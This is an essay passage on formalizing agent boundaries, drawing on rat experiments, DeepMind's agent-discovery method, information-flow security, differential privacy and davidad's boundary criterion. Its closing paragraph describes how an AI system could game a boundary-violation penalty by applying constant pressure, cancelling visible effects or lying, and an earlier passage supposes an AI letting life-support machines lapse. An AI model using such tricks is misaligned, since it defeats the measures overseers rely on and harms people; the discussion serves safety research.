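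The relativity also suggests that people and other animals may use blanket-like representations of the boundary between themselves and their world, as Yon and Corlett (2022) propose in *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*. Such an animal ought to treat its own actions as coming from outside the events it is learning about. Otherwise it would push down a barometer needle and take the low reading as evidence of a storm.

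### Rats that see and rats that do

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, tested whether rats distinguish seeing an event from producing it. Over six days, 32 rats learned three pairings by watching and listening, with 24 repetitions of each: a light before a tone, the same light before sugar water, and a noise together with sugar water. (For half of the rats, the tone and the noise swapped roles, and clicks sometimes replaced the light.) A rat that combined these experiences could treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar water, just as low pressure is a common cause of a falling barometer needle and a storm.

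Blaisdell and colleagues then put a lever in the cage for the first time. For some rats, each press sounded the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in a neighbouring cage that heard the tone at the same moments but could not control it. The researchers counted how often the rats poked their noses into the feeder during each ten-second tone.

A rat that hears the tone without causing it has reason to suspect that it missed the light, and so to expect sugar water, but a rat that produced the tone does not. The rats made fewer pokes after a tone they had produced themselves. Whether they had produced the noise, which had come together with sugar water, made no detectable difference. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann 2006) reports that only 23 rats entered the analysis, because five had not learned to respond to the light and equipment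 failures lost the data of four more. The difference for the tone was significant at the 5% level, and the contrast between tone and noise was right at that threshold.

Another forty rats learned either the common cause or a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar water. In a chain, rats that produce the tone should expect sugar water as much as rats that only hear it. Between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, rats with common-cause training again poked less if they had produced the tone, while rats with chain training showed no such difference. But during the tone, the effect of pressing the lever did not differ reliably between the two groups.

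Critics suggested more simply that a rat busy with a lever has less time for the feeder. The supporting material contains evidence against this, since rats that produced the noise visited the feeder as often as rats that merely heard it. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, repeated the main test with 20 rats and recorded lever contact, feeder visits and movement continuously. They found the same reduction in feeder visits, but neither a mental map of causes nor mere competition between responses fitted the more detailed record. They favour a motivational explanation, in which rats treat a lever in a feeding place somewhat like prey, so a rat that grabs it is already at a high point of its search for food.

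Bowers and Timberlake also describe the prediction in a way that weakens its connection with intervention. If you have just rung your own doorbell, the sound is no evidence of a caller. The same reasoning applies when you observe a cause rather than produce it yourself. Leising, Wong and colleagues, in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, defend the stronger view that actions are special. It seems well supported that rats respond differently to what they do and what they see, but feeder visits cannot show whether they represent a boundary around themselves, as Yon and Corlett suggest.

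### Finding agents by changing the consequences

The method Dalcy recommended comes from *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind. They characterise agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same even if the pipe were wider.

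In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and the mouse ends up on the chosen side only with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this goes left.

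Kenton and colleagues represent this by pairing each variable with a second variable, called its mechanism, that controls how the first responds to its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule, and the ice's mechanism is the probability of slipping. Mechanisms resemble Dawid's regime variables, except that one mechanism may respond to another. An experimenter who moves the cheese once, after the mouse has formed a habit, sets an ordinary variable, but one who moves it on every trial, so that the mouse can learn, sets a mechanism.

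The procedure begins by finding the causal graph. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds all other variables fixed, varies the first of the pair and checks whether the second responds. This tests causal insulation, with the fixed variables as the boundary. If the second variable responds under any setting, the experimenter draws an arrow to it from the first.

Further tests separate ends from means. If the experimenter arranges that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. It still responds to changes in how it gets cheese, even when nothing further depends on the cheese. If its choice has no consequences, it stops adapting. A variable whose mechanism adapts in this way is a decision, and the variable it adapts to for its own sake is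 a goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. They assume, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. They worked through cases on paper and did not run the procedure on physical systems.

One example is a recommender system that chooses content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model came from. If it was trained on past clicks, a change in how people's opinions react to content changes the model, and through it the system's choices. The system then adapts to how it can influence people. The original diagram looked the same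 whether or not the model was trained on past clicks, and the two cases can be distinguished only by their mechanisms.

Another case is a learning system with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. The procedure finds two agents with different goals when the system is described in full detail, and one when it is described with fewer variables. It finds no agents in a system with no decisions.

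Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what one includes in it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps operating as before, so it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a trained AI policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent on its own.

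Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies what a boundary should surround. Critch's infiltration measure could not do this, because it is zero even around an empty patch of grid. But the procedure does not test whether an agent's boundary leaks, which needs a separate experiment. A person whose neighbour can tamper with their medication still adapts to changes in the world, so the procedure would still find an agent there.

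### Flipping one cell at a time

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measured what crosses a boundary when an experimenter disturbs one side. They simulated a ring of 210 cells, each on or off. Ten neighbouring cells formed the inside and followed one update rule, while the other 200 followed another. After 64 steps, they flipped one cell, ran the disturbed and undisturbed versions for 32 steps, and recorded where the two differed.

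This gives three scores between 0 and 1. The outward score is the share of places and times outside that differ after a flip inside, counting only those the disturbance could have reached. The inward score is the same with the sides exchanged. The third score measures how much of a disturbance the inside retains by itself. For this, LuValle and colleagues flipped an inside cell and reset the whole outside to its undisturbed values at every step, so that nothing could leave and come back. If a fair coin decides whether to flip the cell, each place that differs in a deterministic system carries exactly one bit about whether the flip happened. The scores are averages over many places that carry the same bit, so they cannot be added up into a total flow.

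They tested 2,000 pairs of rules, each from 16 random starting states, and measured coupling by multiplying the retained score by the sum of the other two. Coupling was positive for 1,625 pairs and zero for 375. Among the coupled pairs, influence ran mainly inward in 900 and mainly outward in 725. The direction sometimes depended on the size of the inside. For one pair, widening the inside from six cells to twenty changed the influence from mainly inward to mainly outward.

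A test of this kind can miss some influences. With rule 250 inside and rule 30 outside, the inward score was zero. Rule 250 switches a cell on if either of its neighbours is on, so the ten inside cells are soon all on, and an edge cell then stays on whatever its outside neighbour does. But if an experimenter first switched the ten cells off, each edge cell would copy its outside neighbour at the next step. Flipping single cells in the states that the system reaches by itself therefore gives a causal result for those states only. The case resembles that of the intruder who never strikes, except that here the influence is missed because the inside is never in a vulnerable state.

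The inward score also counts influence that arrives through the proper channels, so it measures departures from total isolation. An organism needs some of that influence. LuValle and colleagues prove this for a simple regulator that must answer an unpredictable yes-or-no challenge through a sensor, an internal link and an action. If it fails less than half the time, each of the three must carry information. At a failure rate of 21.2%, each must carry at least a quarter of a bit per challenge.

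The amount of information does not determine whether it helps. In the simulation, one regulator succeeded 78.8% of the time. Another, identical except that it always did the opposite, had exactly the same information scores but succeeded only 21.2% of the time.

### A method that only observes

*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a LessWrong post by Gunnar Zarncke, describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled recordings without performing any interventions. The program discards variables that hardly change, groups the rest by mutual information, and tests whether each group has a Markov blanket. The test allows a small amount of leftover information because real boundaries leak. If the test fails, the program repeats it with fewer, larger groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal ones.

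Zarncke ran the method on simulated controllers in a shared environment. Controllers that interacted or drew on the same resources quickly merged into a single agent. Several separate solar panels that responded identically to the sun were also treated as one agent. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but then accepted it.

The sun is a confounder, and shading one panel would distinguish the two panels because only the shaded one would respond. Zarncke writes that people check for agents in this way, by prodding something to see whether it evades, and cites Kenton and colleagues' method as promising but beyond the scope of the work. Zarncke also warns that a common cause missing from the recording can put an agent's boundary in the wrong place. The post gives no error rates, and Zarncke does not regard the program as ready for real data.

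### What intervening costs

Holding a boundary fixed can destroy it. To test whether a bacterium's membrane insulates its interior, an experimenter would have to lock every receptor in one state while changing the fluid outside. A chemical that did this might well poison the cell, and the result would then reflect the poisoning rather than the membrane's insulation. Disabling the heater to test a room does no harm, but disabling an animal's temperature regulation could kill it. Even in LuValle and colleagues' simulations, resetting the outside sometimes strengthened a response and sometimes suppressed it. They could run an undisturbed version for comparison, but an experimenter has no second copy of a living animal in exactly the same state.

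The number of experiments is another obstacle. With 20 two-valued variables, Kenton and colleagues' basic procedure has 380 ordered pairs to check, and for each pair there are 262,144 ways to fix the other 18 variables. Showing that an arrow is absent requires trying them all, so the total can approach 100 million comparisons. They note that more efficient procedures exist, though these usually require stronger assumptions. Testing only a sample of settings may reveal a leak, but finding none in the sample does not prove that none exists.

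Agents may also respond to the test itself. Kenton and colleagues need the mouse to learn about the new conditions, since otherwise it could not adapt. But a test of insulation requires that the agent not know it is being tested. If the sleeper hears the experimenter coming and lies awake, the experimenter has affected the inside by a route that the lamp does not use.

Finally, an intervention can change the outcome in every single case without changing the probabilities that an experiment compares. Suppose that a hidden fair coin decides each night whether the sleeper wakes when the lamp is on or when it is off. The sleeper then wakes half the time with the lamp on and half the time with it off. By definition, the sleeper is causally insulated from the lamp, although on any given night, switching the lamp after the coin is tossed reverses the outcome. LuValle and colleagues give the same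 example in terms of bits, where the information from the lamp to the sleeper is zero, but two runs with the same coin toss and different lamp settings always have different outcomes.

A simulation can store the coin toss and reuse it when the night is run again, but a second night in a real bedroom has its own toss. As with re-rolling a fair die, one cannot tell from the odds whether the result changed. Averaging over different situations can also mislead. LuValle and colleagues' averaged measure of two-way influence can reach half its maximum if the inside affects the outside in half of all situations and the outside affects the inside in the other half, even though influence never runs both ways in the same situation.

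Park and colleagues' counterfactual spaces make explicit how much an actual night and an imagined one have in common. The two nights can share all of their chance events, none of them, or anything in between. The modeller has to specify how much they share, because the results of interventions on single nights do not determine it. If the two nights share the coin, switching the lamp always changes the outcome. If each has its own coin, the outcomes differ half the time, whether or not anyone switches the lamp.

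## What should count as a violation

Computer security researchers faced the choice between influence and information in the 1980s. Military computers served users with different clearances, and users without clearance were not supposed to learn what the cleared users were doing. Here the cleared users are the inside, V, what appears on the uncleared users' screens is the outside, E, and the danger is that influence or information passes from V to E.

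### Noninterference and nondeducibility

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) models a computer as a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each of them output. The machine keeps cleared users' commands secret from uncleared users if deleting those commands from any sequence doesn't change the output that uncleared users see afterward. This property is called noninterference. Suppose that only cleared users can create a certain file, and that it doesn't exist at first. The machine must then keep reporting to uncleared users that there is no such file, whatever the cleared users do.

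Deleting a command is an intervention. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, made the connection with causation exact. They used a version of noninterference for machines that behave partly at random, which compares the probabilities of outputs. They proved that it fails exactly when setting the secret inputs differently changes the probabilities of the public outputs while the public inputs stay fixed. If v is the secret inputs, b the public inputs and e the public outputs, noninterference requires

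p(e | do(b), do(v)) = p(e | do(b), do(v′))

for all values. This is causal insulation with the inside and the outside exchanged.

Nondeducibility, which David Sutherland proposed in 1986, is about what an observer can work out. A lecture in Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* introduces the idea through possible worlds. Someone who knows nothing could be in any of them, and each observation narrows them down. A secret leaks if the observation rules out a secret value that was otherwise possible. McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, restates the condition for no leak as

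if p(v) > 0 and p(e) > 0, then p(v | e) > 0

Nondeducibility is a weak protection, because an observer can become 99% sure of a secret without ruling out any alternative. McLean objected that it is also symmetric. Suppose an uncleared user picks a number from a list, and the machine shows it to a cleared user, who must then pick a different one. An uncleared user who picks 7 can deduce that the cleared user did not, so nondeducibility fails, even though the only influence ran from the public side to the secret side.

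McLean tried to restore the direction by using time. The secret state should add nothing to a prediction of the next public state:

p(eₜ₊₁ | vₜ, eₜ) = p(eₜ₊₁ | eₜ)

This is the condition for zero transfer entropy with one-step histories, stated ten years before Schreiber's paper. Critch's exfiltration has the same form. McLean found that the condition counts some harmless systems as violations. For example, a computer might copy every public entry to a secret log before writing it to the public file, so that a crash can't leave an entry unlogged. The log then predicts the public file one step ahead, because both come from what the uncleared user typed. McLean concluded that for a true breach "we need both a statistical dependency and a causal dependency".

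Whether the log is harmless depends on how the machine keeps the order. If it writes to the log first but never checks it, the log has no influence on the public file. If it checks the log before each public entry, a cleared user could block the entry by erasing the log, so the log would influence the public file. A record of normal operation would look the same in both cases.

Noninterference also has gaps. It protects what cleared users type, but not what the machine computes. In another of McLean's examples, a machine generates a secret cryptographic key from public inputs. The machine could display the key on every screen without violating noninterference, because it received no secret input. McLean's remedy is to treat the program that generates the key as a secret input. Goguen and Meseguer also explicitly excluded unauthorized conclusions that users draw from authorized information.

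### The smoker and the study

Conclusions of that kind are the main difficulty when researchers publish statistics about people. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The study revealed something about Mary, but it would have revealed the same thing if she had not taken part.

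Mary's case has the same structure as the timer that controls both the street lamp and the alarm clock. The effect of smoking on lungs is a common cause of the study's result and Mary's health. Suppose the insurer knows that Mary smokes, and at first thinks smokers are equally likely to have a 15% or a 1% risk of cancer. When the study shows that the risk is 15%, the insurer's estimate for Mary rises from 8% to 15%. The study's result and Mary's future health share about 0.06 bits of information. But the insurer has not affected Mary's lungs, and her lungs did not affect the result if she wasn't in the study.

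A rule that nobody may learn anything about Mary would forbid the study, and with it the benefit to Mary if the finding persuades her to stop smoking. Dwork's alternative is differential privacy, which limits what Mary's own data can do. Let K be a randomized procedure that turns a database into a published result, for instance by adding noise to a count. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's row and any set S of results,

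p(K(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × p(K(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing Mary's row can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The study's conclusion may still harm her, but taking part adds very little to her risk of harm.

Researchers later disagreed about whether this guarantee assumes that different people's data are independent. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, traced the dispute to the difference between observing a value and setting it. In their example, Ada and her son Byron join a survey about a genetic disease that they either both have or both lack. Someone who learns that Byron answered "yes" then knows that Ada did too. Two rows differ from the case where Byron answered "no", so with ε = 0.1 the probability of a result may differ by up to 22%. If Byron instead changes the answer on his own form, Ada's stays the same,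 and the limit is 10.5% again.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to

p(o | do(d)) ≤ e^ε × p(o | do(d′))

for every result o, every pair of answers d and d′ that one person might give, and every possible population. This needs no assumption about how people's data are related. When ε is zero, no answer has any effect on the result, which is noninterference.

The guarantee covers Ada's answer but not her genes, because an intervention on her genes would also change Byron's and so alter two rows. Tschantz and colleagues cite a distinction by the computer scientist Frank McSherry between secrets "from you", which you hand over, and secrets "about you", which others may infer without your help. Ada can withhold her answer, but to prevent inferences about her genes she would also have to persuade other people to stay out of the survey. Tschantz and colleagues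 therefore see the causal view as useful for a person deciding whether to take part, and the view based on association as useful for the participants as a group.

### Six cases

The table below applies screening off and causal insulation to six kinds of possible violation. Insulation has two columns, one for the outside's influence on the inside and one for the reverse.

| Case | Does screening off fail? | Does insulation fail inward? | Does insulation fail outward? |
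|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer infers a smoker's risk from a study of other people | Yes | No | No |
| A hidden microphone records the sleeper | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poison or a lie arrives through the mouth or ears | No | No | No |
| An intruder could get in but never does | No | Yes | No |
| A neighbour secretly drugs the sleeper to cancel every change of mood | No, if only the mood is on record | Yes | Yes |
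| An intruder re-rolls a die in the bedroom | No, if nobody knows how it lay before | No, if nobody knows how it lay before | No |

**Prediction.** Screening off fails for the insurer because of the study. If the insurer had relied only on what Mary shows the world, such as the smell of smoke on her coat, those facts would belong to the boundary, and the insurer's guess would add no information beyond them. Mary might still object to a guess that was too accurate. But it is hard to call either guess a violation of her boundary, since nothing passed through it by an improper route.

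The microphone reads information from the sleeper without changing the sleeper, so a definition that counted only inward influence would permit it. Screening off fails here, but it would also fail for a hidden loudspeaker that disturbs the sleeper, so its failure does not show which kind of intrusion took place. Changing the inside and watching the outside for an effect does show whether information is getting out. Tschantz and colleagues describe two old methods of this kind. A mapmaker adds a street that does not exist and looks for it on competitors' maps, and an investigator gives each suspected leaker a slightly different document and waits to see which version reaches the newspapers. Nobody can plant a false thought in a sleeper so precisely, so for minds, screening off may be the only practical measure because it requires only observation.

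Poisoning someone's water does not count as bypassing the boundary on any of the tests if the boundary's state includes exactly what is in the glass the person drinks. Once that is fixed, it makes no difference who filled the glass or why. But suppose the boundary's state records only that the person drank some water, and one glass in 100 contains a tasteless poison that always kills. What the poisoner did then provides about 0.08 bits of information about the drinker beyond what the boundary's state provides, and it affects the drinker even with that state held fixed. So whether poisoning counts as bypassing the boundary depends on how much detail the modeller includes in the boundary's state. A lie likewise counts as bypassing the boundary if the boundary's state records that someone spoke but not what they said.

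When an intrusion is possible but never happens, causal insulation fails even though infiltration is zero. This is a weakness, like an unlocked door, but nobody has been wronged. Causal insulation describes what could happen, so it is the right test for choosing a lock, but its failure is not yet a violation. A violation requires that someone has acted, and we have to ask what that particular act changed.

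**The hidden controller.** Like the heater with the outdoor thermometer, the neighbour detects the sleeper's inclination and cancels it, so the sleeper's mood has no correlation with the dose. An observer who recorded the inclination as well as the mood would find that the doses match the inclination perfectly. But infiltration would still be zero, because anyone who knows the inclination already knows the dose.

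### The re-rolled die

A fair die lies under a cup in the bedroom. An intruder shakes the cup, puts it back without looking and leaves. There is a 5/6 chance that a different face is now up, but each face still has a probability of 1/6, so an experimenter who only looks under the cup afterwards will never find a difference between nights with an intruder and nights without one.

The intruder's influence appears once we know the die's earlier state. If the die showed a four, it will certainly still show a four in the morning if nobody intrudes, but only with probability 1/6 if somebody does. If the intruder comes with probability 1/2 each night, infiltration is about 0.65 bits per night. Critch's measure detects this intrusion because it conditions on the present state of the inside, and a measure that ignored that state would miss it.

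Now suppose the owner is still shaking the cup when the intruder jogs the table. There is no earlier result to compare with, and the jog doesn't change the probabilities. To work out which number would have come up otherwise, someone would need to know the exact motion of the owner's hand, which nobody can record. If the die decides which of six patients receives a kidney, re-rolling it after it has landed will probably take the kidney from the patient who had won it. Jogging the table beforehand leaves each patient's chance unchanged, and nobody can identify a loser. It therefore seems reasonable to count the re-roll as a violation and the jog as a trespass that did no measurable harm to the draw.

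Encryption is like the jogged die, but in the outward direction. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to get a key, 0 or 1, and publishes 1 if a secret bit differs from the key and 0 if they match. For any given toss, a different secret would have produced a different published bit. But the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so nobody without the key learns anything about the secret. McLean observes that encryption violates noninterference in its original form, but can satisfy a condition on probabilities if one treats it as adding random noise.

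A secret is safe if nobody can infer it, so its owner only needs the probabilities to stay unchanged. That isn't enough for the owner of the die, who cares which face is up. This is a strong reason to measure outward disclosure and inward influence separately. Dalcy similarly guesses that boundaries need one measure for information and another for causation. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a post that collects work on the subject, divides an agent's boundary into the unique ability to observe certain things and the unique ability to control certain things, and compares these with the permissions to read and write a computer file.

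Critch's two measures separate what gets in from what gets out, but both measure information. The cases suggest using information to measure only what gets out, and intervention to measure what gets in. This is still imperfect, because information also counts the insurer's inference from the study. One can exclude that inference by measuring, as differential privacy does, how much the disclosure depended on something taken from Mary.

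### Crossings that the inside allows

Much of what crosses a boundary is welcome. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives the example of Alex and Bailey, two paramecia (single-celled organisms). Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex does this while letting Bailey's own decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane too, Critch counts the exchange as a crossing but not a violation, regardless of how much DNA they exchange.

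A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a post on using boundaries to define an agent's safety, raised a harder case. Cells often let in viruses by the same means as nutrients, so how can we count only the virus as a violation without referring to what the cell prefers? Critch's definition suggests an answer, because it requires the decision rule to keep describing the organism. A cell still follows its rule after taking in sugar, but not after a virus has taken it over.

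This answer doesn't work as well for people. A swindler can exploit the victim's way of making decisions while leaving it intact, and so commits no violation. A surgeon completely interrupts the patient's decision-making for several hours. In a discussion below the 2023 compilation, one reader used surgery as an example of an ethical intrusion. The reply was that the patient's consent removes the conflict, although consent doesn't excuse every intrusion. Applying this requires treating the decision made before the operation as covering the hours of unconsciousness, which goes beyond predicting the patient's next state from the present one.

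How the agent came to consent also matters. A discussion under *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) describes a membrane as a filter that the agent adjusts, as when somebody invites a guest to dinner. According to one comment, manipulation can lead the agent to set the filter so that it lets harmful things in. The harmful crossing then follows the agent's own rule, so we have to look for the violation in the earlier manipulation. But if the manipulation was spoken, it came through the ears, as honest advice does, and neither screening off nor insulation distinguishes the two.

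### Prediction error as the measure

Davidad has proposed a criterion that compares what an action does with what would have happened without it. It starts from an abstract model of a person, which includes the usual ways in which people perceive and act, and no other route across the boundary. For comparison, it takes the best model with the same variables that does allow influences across the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it causes the ordinary model to predict worse relative to the more permissive one. If gap stands for the ordinary model's prediction error minus the permissive model's, the condition is

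gap(do(action)) > gap(do(no action))

This combines the two traditions, because the gap measures how well one can predict, as infiltration does, but compares interventions. It also detects the intruder who flips the inside at every step, whom infiltration misses. Davidad's ordinary model describes how people usually are, so it does not adapt to the intruder and keeps making errors. Re-rolling a die would also count as a violation, because the ordinary model predicts that a die at rest will stay as it is.

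In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad applied the criterion to seven cases that a reader had suggested:

- Speech that distracts someone is probably not a violation, since it uses the ordinary senses. A sound that causes damage, or that goes beyond what the model covers, would be one.
- Destroying all of a person's food sources is almost surely not a violation.
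- Withholding a cure from someone who is dying is definitely not one, because an omission has no counterfactual impact.
- Sealing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably is one, because the ordinary model assumes that people can walk to a nearby street. If the person is already imprisoned, more concrete adds no further error.
- Giving someone free food that they would have bought anyway is probably not one, provided that they have the usual control over whether to accept it.
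- Offering a bad trade to someone who will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen is definitely not one.
- Showing them the advertisement may be one, depending on whether the ordinary model covers its effect.

The example of a person behind a metre of concrete shows how much this criterion differs from both screening off and insulation. The person is better insulated from the street than before, and almost totally isolated, but their actions no longer have their normal effects. Anyone who thinks that imprisonment violates a boundary is therefore protecting a person's ability to affect the outside, which neither original definition mentions.

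The verdict on food is the hardest to accept, since starvation kills as surely as poison. It probably follows because a model that includes eating already predicts what happens to people who can't eat. Davidad accepts that rules about boundaries don't cover such cases, and would add a few positive goals for AI systems, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. Another reader objected to the verdict on omission, asking whether it still holds when the disease is about to break through the boundary and the cure would stop it. It must hold if violations are judged by comparison with doing nothing. The discussion of the 2023 compilation includes a more extreme case, in which an AI system runs the whole economy until people can no longer manage without it, then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. One reply was that stopping would be a kind of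 theft if the system had promised its support.

Davidad calls advertising a weak point of the concept. Extreme new forms of persuasion would violate the boundary, but existing forms would not, even though they are "already pretty bad", because the model of normal life includes them. Any other kind of manipulation would also stop counting as a violation if it became common enough for the model to predict its effects. Davidad would therefore add separate protections against psychological harm. One option is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, and to have less capable AI systems reject any proposed action that amounts to a message.

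Another commenter argued that an enemy can hurt a person without crossing any boundary. If Bob remembers what Steve cares about, he can create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, while ensuring that Steve never finds out. Nothing inside Steve changes, and Bob learns nothing new about him. A third reader expected every precise definition either to leave easy ways to destroy an agent without piercing the membrane or to be so broad that people constantly pierce one another's membranes. Starvation illustrates the first problem and total isolation the second. The post makes a weaker claim than the one these critics attack, since it offers boundaries as a minimum standard of safety and expresses doubt that they capture all of it.

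### Thresholds and baselines

If any influence at all counted as a violation, everyone would be violating everyone else's boundaries all the time, because all bodies attract each other through gravity and every voice in the street slightly moves the air in the bedroom. The same problem came up early in computer security. McLean notes that noninterference is too strong for most real systems, because even from a message that the disk is nearly full, uncleared users can infer something about what cleared users have stored. Engineers often permit such flows and monitor them.

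Differential privacy offers a more exact remedy. Tschantz and colleagues generalize its limit to the effect of any variable on any other. Applied to the inside of a boundary, it becomes

p(v | do(b), do(e)) ≤ e^ε × p(v | do(b), do(e′))

for all values. With ε = 0 this is causal insulation, and a larger ε tolerates more influence. Unlike an average number of bits, it does not shrink when an intrusion is rare, because it covers every outside value equally.

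A limit on the ratio of probabilities can be too strict for the same reason. Raising someone's risk of death from one in a billion to two in a billion doubles it, and so does raising it from 40% to 80%. The wall with a hole let through only about 0.03 bits, but it has no finite ε. This is because, when the pane is bright, the person is asleep with probability 0.1 if the lamp is off and zero if it is on, and no multiple of zero is 0.1. In practice, one would probably also want to limit the absolute change in probability, with a lower limit for death than for waking up.

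Small permitted influences also add up. If 1,000 studies use a person's data, each with ε = 0.01, the combined guarantee has ε = 10, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 22,000. Dwork therefore calls the choice of ε a social question, which depends on how much exposure a person accumulates over a lifetime. Small influences across a boundary must add up too, so a limit on each advertisement or noisy neighbour does little without a limit on how many there are.

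Besides a threshold for how much change to allow, we need a baseline to measure the change from. Tschantz and colleagues review an experiment on Google's advertisements in which researchers posed as two users with different profiles. Advertisements vary between visits even for the same user, so the researchers posed as one of the users twice and counted only differences larger than those between the two identical visits. A profile that suggested a gay man received many more advertisements for nursing schools, a connection that nobody would have noticed by looking at the advertisements alone.

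For a person, there is no neutral visit to repeat as a baseline. Davidad's baseline is a world in which the action doesn't take place, so adding concrete around a prisoner doesn't count as a violation. If the baseline were what people are normally entitled to, the prisoner's situation would be a violation for as long as it lasted, and withholding the cure might be one too. Choosing between these baselines is partly a moral decision, which can't be settled by measuring information or influence.

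### Passing the test by chance or by design

Observation and experiment also differ in how easily a violation can go unnoticed. Tschantz and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot be certain that there is interference, because a system that ignores its inputs could always have produced the same outputs. The analyst also cannot be certain that there is no interference, because a different input might have produced a different output.

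An experimenter can make it improbable that a sleeper's waking matches a lamp by chance. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin each night for ten nights to set the lamp, and the sleeper wakes on exactly the nights when the lamp is on. If the lamp has no influence on the sleeper, the chance of this match is 1 in 1,024. This reasoning requires that the experimenter control the lamp, since otherwise a shared timer could both turn on the lamp and wake the sleeper.

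The weakness becomes more serious when the measured party has a reason to score well. An AI system penalized for infiltration could lower its score by leaving people alone. It could also exert exactly the same pressure at every step, so that the pressure adds no information for predicting the person's behaviour, or cancel the visible effects, as the neighbour with the drugs does. Random interventions on the system's actions would expose both tricks, since the person would respond when the pressure changed, but would miss a lie that the person believes for the usual reasons, because the lie arrives through the senses and works exactly as honest speech does.
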